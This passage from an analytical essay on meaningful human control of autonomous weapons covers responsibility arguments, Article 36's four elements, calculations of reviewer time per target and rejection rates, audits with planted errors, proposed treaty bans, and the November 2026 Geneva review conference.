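Wood's argument depends on a distinction between machines that extend a person's will and machines to which a person hands over the decision. He compares a weapon to his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F (about 22°C) and which then runs the heating and cooling without further input from him. He thinks a smarter thermostat would still extend his will. Suppose it learns to detect how warm he feels, and it cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater on a day when a colleague with a medical condition visits. The colleague may fall ill. Wood would say that he controlled the thermostat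 all along and failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

On this view, people remain responsible for a weapon even when they cannot stop it. A gunner cannot recall a shell, but nobody holds the shell responsible for where it lands. Wood also thinks that some definitions of meaningful human control amount to bans, because they would never allow anyone to use an autonomous weapon autonomously. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues that people can have meaningful control over military systems because the systems' autonomy is limited.

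Davidovic supports part of this case. She sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and drawing a box on a map, then describing the targets inside it, if the information is equally good. She also points out that advance settings are an established practice. The commander of a ship with the American Aegis system can choose in advance how much autonomy the system will have against each type of threat. But long use does not make a practice safe, and Aegis was involved in one of the accidents that Bode and Watts studied.

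Her argument depends on the officer's information being "equally good" in both cases. An officer who chooses one launcher has information about that launcher, while one who describes launchers for the weapon to find within a set area has information about a category, and the weapon will later apply that description to objects the officer has never seen. The information may be equally good when the weapon searches open sea for ten minutes, but it is unlikely to be when the weapon searches a town for six hours.

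Critics are troubled that control in Wood's sense does not prevent harm, since he can control the thermostat and still make his colleague ill. Such control mostly establishes who is to blame. Campaigners wanted meaningful human control to protect people as well, which is why Article 36 asked for adequate information about each attack. Wood also assumes that states and commanders act in good faith and try to obey the law, since rules would not matter to them otherwise. That assumption is fair enough for a philosophical argument, but it leaves out the common danger that a well-meaning commander in a hurry may draw the box too large.

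He and the campaigners agree more than his phrase about bans suggests, because Moyes also counts limits on targets, area and time as a form of control. They disagree more sharply about how much one launch may cover and whether a weapon may ever attack people.

### The car beside the launcher

The difference between these defences is easiest to see when something changes just before an attack. Suppose the aircraft has found the launcher, and then a family's car pulls up beside it.

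| Defence | Who can respond to the car | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Machines process, people judge | The officer, before approving | The car appears on the screen, and the officer has time to look |
| Handover by design | The person monitoring the aircraft | That person notices the car and is ready to take over |
| Advance directive or mission command | The software, if nobody is in contact | The commander foresaw such a case, and the sensors can recognise it |
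| Off-the-loop weapon with prior limits | Nobody; the weapon keeps to its limits | The limits already rule out the attack |

When defenders say that machines process and people judge, they are saying that a person judges each attack. With an off-the-loop weapon, people may use careful judgement when they write a directive or set limits, but nobody judges whether to attack a particular launcher with a car beside it. A minister who defended such a weapon by saying that people make the decisions in a human-machine team would be misdescribing how it works. Under the Dutch handover, a person judges each attack only while the person and the machine are in contact.

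Giving up judgement at the moment of attack may still be worthwhile. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that deciding early allows more time to think but gives less accurate information, while deciding late does the reverse. A commander who spent a day studying the area might protect more civilians than an officer with six seconds and a blurred image. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend doing both where possible, with most moral decisions made early and a person able to adjust the plan at the end. If nobody can intervene once the weapon is operating, people can make only the early decisions.

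### A named person and a fair chance

All these defenders name somebody who must answer for an attack, but it is harder to ensure that this person had a fair chance to prevent the harm.

Devitt says legal responsibility requires an identifiable person who directs what the machine does and is accountable for its behaviour. Moral responsibility, in her account, also requires that the person chose freely, knew the relevant facts, and was able to act on them and foresee the consequences. She says a commander who receives only part of the information, because someone wants a particular decision, does not meet this standard.

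Suppose engineers discover that their software misidentifies lorries carrying pipes as missile launchers when the sun is low, but the summary they send to the commander leaves this out. The commander signs the directive, and the aircraft kills a lorry driver. Investigators can quickly identify the commander. But the commander did not know about the fault and perhaps had no reason to ask. The engineers knew but had no authority over the mission.

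Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons create no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. There is such a chain in this example, but nobody in it had both the knowledge and the authority to prevent the death. The government's 2024 assurance that accountability can never pass to a machine likewise rules out blaming the aircraft, but doesn't establish that any person could have saved the driver.

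Even legal accountability may fail. Courts judge decisions about civilian harm by what a reasonable commander would have done, and a reasonable commander who read the same summary might also have signed. The driver's family would then know who signed, but the court would not find that person at fault. The signature would do even less to make the commander accountable if the commander had 40 directives to sign that afternoon or expected punishment for refusing. It would do much more if the engineers had reported the problem and the commander had ignored it.

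The two accounts of command also differ on who should be accountable. Devitt wants specific people to be responsible. She mentions proposed Australian legislation that would make a software company liable for a crash while a car is driving itself. But she thinks war is different because states use force for political ends and others need to see who is answerable. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the whole military unit, while insisting that the commander keeps ultimate authority. A unit's procedures may well catch more mistakes than one person could, but if they fail, it may be hard to say who should have acted differently.

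The difficulty grows with the number of machines. Devitt suggests that a senior commander should understand the directive for every autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. She cites a forecast of task forces with hundreds of people and several thousand robots. Nobody could study that many machines closely, so she would give senior leaders a summary of the main decisions and limits. They would then depend on whoever wrote the summary, as the commander did in the lorry case.

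A directive could help show whether the commander who signed it had a fair chance to exercise judgement, by recording which test results the commander saw, how much time there was to study them and whether refusing was a real option. Devitt argues that commanders need good information and freedom to decide, but none of the nine items on her list clearly requires a record of either.

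## How could one tell whether human control is real?

A log of what a commander read before signing a directive would help an investigator, but it would not show how much reading is enough. Article 36 (2016) tried to define adequate control in a background paper for the Geneva talks. It started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer suggests it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any real sense.

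### Article 36's four elements

Article 36 divides control into four elements:

1. The technology is predictable and reliable, and its users can understand how it works.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
3. A person judges and acts in time, and can intervene later if necessary.
4. The commander is accountable, and so are the people who build the technology, maintain it and supply the information.

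The second element depends heavily on how large an area the weapon covers and for how long. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre of a valley. A weapon that searches two square kilometres for half an hour will meet about one vehicle, while a weapon that searches 20 square kilometres for six hours will meet about 120. The commanders using these weapons have both limited the area and the time, but the one using the second weapon knows far less about what it will find.

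The law of war requires people to judge each "attack", but one attack can include several strikes, and the law does not specify when a single judgement stops being enough. The NGO Article 36 gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are close together in an area the commander knows well, treating their destruction as one attack seems reasonable. The more they spread out, the less the commander knows about what surrounds each vehicle. Article 36 fears that states with more autonomous weapons will interpret "attack" more broadly to fit those weapons.

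Article 36 offered the four elements as a framework for agreeing on limits and did not draw that line either. A government could endorse all four without committing to any numerical limit. Article 36 accepted that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" until somebody defines the control required.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) gets closer to a usable test by turning the elements into questions for officials who review new weapons. Reviewers would ask what else might match the target profile, including people, what the system reports once it is running, and whether the commander can switch it off or change its settings. Article 36 also wanted a new review whenever someone changes the software or connects existing parts differently, for example if an armed drone starts taking firing instructions from a separate computer. This requirement would suit the Digital Targeting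 Web, which the ministry expects to keep evolving.

### What an outsider would need to see

Government reviewers can examine a system before it enters service. A court, an inspector or a committee of MPs would also need evidence of how people use it. Based on the four elements, they could ask for five things.

| Measure | What to ask for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | The full range of times, not only the average | An officer can leave a file open without reading it |
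| Access to evidence | Whether officers could see the images and dates behind a proposal, and whether they looked | The evidence may itself be out of date |
| Rejection rate | The share of proposals that officers refused, with reasons | A low rate fits both good software and poor checking |
| Power to stop an attack | How long it takes in trials to call off a strike after something changes | A link that works in trials may fail under jamming |
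| Records | Each proposal, the evidence shown, the software version, the decision and the result | Nobody may have found out what the strike hit |

Critics mention time most often as a measure of control. According to an account by UNA-UK, the British United Nations Association, all the panellists at a 2025 roundtable in Westminster agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target lacks meaningful control. The Stop Killer Robots campaign co-hosted the event, but the panel included Noah Sylvia of RUSI.

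Nobody approves individual shots when a Phalanx gun is in automatic mode, so an inspector would need to know how long the commander had to decide whether to turn on that mode and what the commander knew about nearby aircraft.

The power to stop an attack also depends on a few seconds. Suppose a missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, an officer needs 25 seconds to notice a car and react, and the command takes five seconds to reach the missile. The officer has ten seconds to spare. If the flight takes only 25 seconds, the officer can't stop the attack in time, even with a working abort button. These figures are also invented, but a trial could measure the real ones.

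The other measures can be checked only if records are kept. If, as Overton says, the ministry fails to record civilian harm, its logs might show who approved a strike but not whether the target was right. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* makes a related demand of the American government: if software assesses proportionality, the senior people who accept the risk must understand how accurate the software is.

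Armed forces have good reasons to keep individual targets secret. Totals and ranges reveal much less, and an inspector with security clearance could check them against the logs.

### A thousand targets in a day

The time available for each target depends on the number of people sharing the work:

minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours each ÷ targets

If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours and software proposes 1,000 targets, they have 60 × 20 × 12 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target. That is an upper limit, because it leaves no time for breaks or meetings and allows only one reviewer per target. If two people must check every target separately, each has 7.2 minutes.

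The same formula helps check claims about speed. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour, and calculates that this allows under four seconds per decision. That is correct if people make the decisions one after another. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have 72 seconds for each target, and a headquarters that wanted to keep 14.4 minutes per target would need 240 reviewers.

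If 10% of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers never reject a correct one, the result depends on how many wrong ones they approve.

| | Reviewers miss 20% of errors | Reviewers miss 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 90 |
| Share of all proposals refused | 8% | 1% |

A person approved every strike at both headquarters, so a minister could truthfully give Parliament that assurance about either one, although the second would attack more than four times as many wrong targets as the first.

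The 10% is only an assumption, and real error rates may be much higher or lower. According to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects with 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy drops below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures do not give the share of wrong proposals, because a wrongly identified object does not always become a proposed target.

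Reviewers also cannot safely use the software's confidence score to decide which proposals to skim. Military Times reported that an experimental US Air Force system was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 but gave a confidence score of 90%.

In a simpler illustration, Drone Wars UK says that if AI makes it possible to strike 1,000 targets a day, a 1% failure rate could mean ten incidents a day with civilian casualties. This 1% is the share of strikes that go wrong after all the checks, while the 10% in the table is the share of proposals that are wrong before anyone checks them. Reviewers would have to catch 90 of 100 wrong proposals to leave ten wrong strikes. The number of wrong strikes may also differ from the number that harm civilians, because a missile may hit an empty building by mistake, or hit the right launcher and kill civilians nearby.

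Drone Wars UK concludes that more strikes will inevitably mean more civilian casualties. That depends on how far the failure rate falls. If an air force makes 100 strikes a day and 5% go wrong, it has five failures. At 1,000 strikes a day, it would have fewer failures only if the rate fell below 0.5%. Better software and more careful checking might achieve this, but an air force that claimed this improvement would need records of what its strikes hit to support the claim.

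### Two explanations for a low rejection rate

Suppose an inspector learns only that reviewers refused ten of 1,000 proposals. The software may have made ten mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, or it may have made 100 and they caught ten, as in the second column of the table. The rejection rate is 1% either way, but no wrong targets get through in the first case and 90 do in the second.

If reviewers sometimes refuse correct proposals, the rejection rate has two parts:

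rejection rate = (share wrong × share of wrong ones caught) + (share correct × share of correct ones refused)

The inspector knows the rejection rate on the left-hand side but none of the shares on the right. A high rate is ambiguous too, since it may come from poor software or from reviewers who reject good targets. Tracking the rate over time does not solve the problem, because a fall from 8% to 1% in a year could mean that the software improved or that the reviewers stopped checking the targets.

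### Planting errors in exercises

An exercise with planted errors could separate the two explanations. The organisers might mix 950 verified proposals with 50 that they know to be wrong. Reviewers would use their usual screens and work at their usual pace, without knowing which proposals were wrong. The organisers could then count the wrong proposals that reviewers approved and the correct ones they refused. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

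If the reviewers catch 45 of the 50 planted errors, a low rejection rate in real operations probably means that the software makes few errors, whereas if they catch only five, it probably means that they are missing many. The share they catch also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. Reviewers who catch 10% of planted errors and correctly reject ten real proposals a day are probably receiving about 100 wrong proposals a day and approving 90 of them.

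The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. Some could be lorries carrying pipes, and others sites whose records are years out of date. The organisers could give half the reviewers recent images and the other half only the old record. If the first group caught the outdated sites and the second did not, the main problem would be missing evidence, not carelessness. Varying the time per target would show whether reviewers catch more errors in 14 minutes than in one.

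Staff without the software should take the same test. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, pointed out that the concept rests on an assumption that people have controlled weapons in past and present operations. If staff using older methods missed just as many errors, the software would not have weakened human control, although it might still increase the number of targets staff approved.

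Such tests have limits. People who know they are in an exercise may look harder than usual. Developers could also train operators to recognise the planted errors without making them better at finding others, which is a version of Davidovic's worry about testing. With only 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% could easily be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The method also works only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a building listed as a barracks is actually a school, and not for judgements such as whether a launcher is worth the lives of two people in the house beside it.

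### What campaigners would ban

Campaigners would oppose keeping some weapons even if their test results were good. Minor and Moyes's *Key resource* (2020) presented Article 36's treaty model, which the wider campaign, Stop Killer Robots, published as *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems* (2021). The model covers every system that uses sensors to determine where and when force will occur, without a person specifically setting the time and place.

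| Type of system | Proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Targets people | Ban | A sentry gun that fires when it senses a person, such as the Super aEgis II in automatic mode |
| Does not allow meaningful human control | Ban | A weapon with target profiles that come from machine learning, or that can change during use without human approval |
| Everything else in scope | Duties on design and use, including limits on targets, location and duration | The Brimstone anti-tank missile and the Phalanx gun |

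Article 36's *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019) gives several reasons for the ban on targeting people. A machine may attack the wrong people, such as civilians or soldiers who can no longer fight. Measures to reduce that risk might weaken people's protection in the long run. The paper also raises the question of how and why a machine makes someone a target. According to the 2020 model, killing by machine also treats people as objects, so Article 36 would keep the ban even if a machine never made a mistake.

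One difficulty is that this rule depends on what the sensors look for rather than on who dies. A Brimstone missile that recognises a tank also kills the crew. Campaigners can reply that a machine that looks for tanks does not have to classify people, and that civilians seldom drive tanks. The point about civilians concerns safety and could be tested, but the point about classifying people is a moral claim that no error rate could settle.

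The ban on profiles from machine learning would be broad. The aircraft in the earlier example learned to recognise missile launchers from images, so under this model it would not be allowed to attack by itself, even if trials showed that it made fewer mistakes than a system with hand-written rules. Article 36 argues that nobody could sufficiently control the effects of such a profile in a particular use. Opponents of the rule could answer that extensive testing can make a weapon predictable even if nobody can explain each result. They would then have to show that the tests covered the conditions in which commanders would use it.

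The 2020 model seems to leave out much of the software that now worries campaigners. If an officer approves a strike on a particular building at a particular time, a person has set where and when force will occur. Maven and ASGARD would then fall outside the treaty unless the approval was too empty to count. The measures of time, evidence and rejections could help decide that, but the model includes no provision for who would check.

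Some of the duties have wide support. Article 36 (2020) told governments that many of them had raised the idea of limits on time, area or target profiles, whatever their views on regulation. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) keeps the same combination of bans and duties.

Burt would go further and make it a war crime to use weapons that are not under human control. He also wanted Britain to have an AI law with no military exemption and a regulator independent of government. Such a regulator could run the exercises with planted errors, although he did not propose this.

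### The case for existing law

In 2024 the UK government told the UN that there is "no gap" in how the law of war applies to autonomy in weapons. It argued that the law regulates conduct whatever the technology, so a commander may not attack civilians with an autonomous drone any more than with a rifle. States must already review new weapons and ensure that commanders have access to legal advisers. The government also said that autonomous systems could improve compliance by giving people better evidence and more timely analysis.

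Existing law is demanding. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* emphasises the duty to do everything feasible to make sure that a target is military, and argues that this requires human judgement. The UN mission applied the same duty, without needing a new treaty, when it condemned the strike on the school in Minab, but by then the children were dead. Existing law can support a finding that checks were inadequate, but it does not specify in advance how much checking a headquarters must do.

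Article 36 makes a similar objection to relying on national weapon reviews. If autonomous weapons gradually broaden what governments mean by an "attack", reviewers will judge later weapons by the broader meaning, and the test will weaken along with the control it is supposed to protect. Burt told the Lords that states have deliberately stretched the law to justify drone assassinations and could do the same for autonomous weapons.

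Because Britain relies on its own procedures, any exemption from them also matters. Drone Wars UK reported that ministers gave a new £100 million taskforce for military AI "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It did not report that these exemptions cover the legal review of weapons, but outsiders would want to know whether they do.

The government's strongest argument against a treaty is that, without the main military powers, it would bind the states that least need restraining. The government told the UN that any international rules would have to apply to all the countries developing these weapons or likely to, so those countries must negotiate them. Campaigners reply that a clear ban can influence states that stay outside it. At the Westminster roundtable, Andy Bailey of the UK campaign pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

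Despite these arguments, Britain could still publish measures of control now, without waiting for any other country. It says that human involvement must result in meaningful human control, and it could report how long its officers have to decide and how often they catch planted errors.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to begin negotiating new law at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The group of government experts had already produced a list of "elements for an instrument". Drone Wars UK was pessimistic, citing reports that larger military states had weakened the draft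 at the last preparatory meeting.

In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution in favour of negotiating additional rules by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. According to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But the resolution left open whether the rules would be binding, and a majority is not enough in Geneva, where any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

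Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the proposal failed.

Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The UN Secretary-General, however, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate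 to negotiate one.

Britain joined the consensus. Its earlier public statements had given little sign of a change of policy. On 20 October, a Foreign Office minister was asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister mentioned UN discussions, a separate international process on responsible military AI, and NATO, but did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

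After the conference Luke Pollard repeated the commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He said the expert group would consider how existing law applies, what measures would put it into practice, and whether states need to codify or develop it. In 2024 the government said there was no legal gap to fill. It has now made a small shift by accepting a process to examine whether there is one, but it has not promised to support a binding treaty. Even if the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, a single government could block its adoption under the convention.
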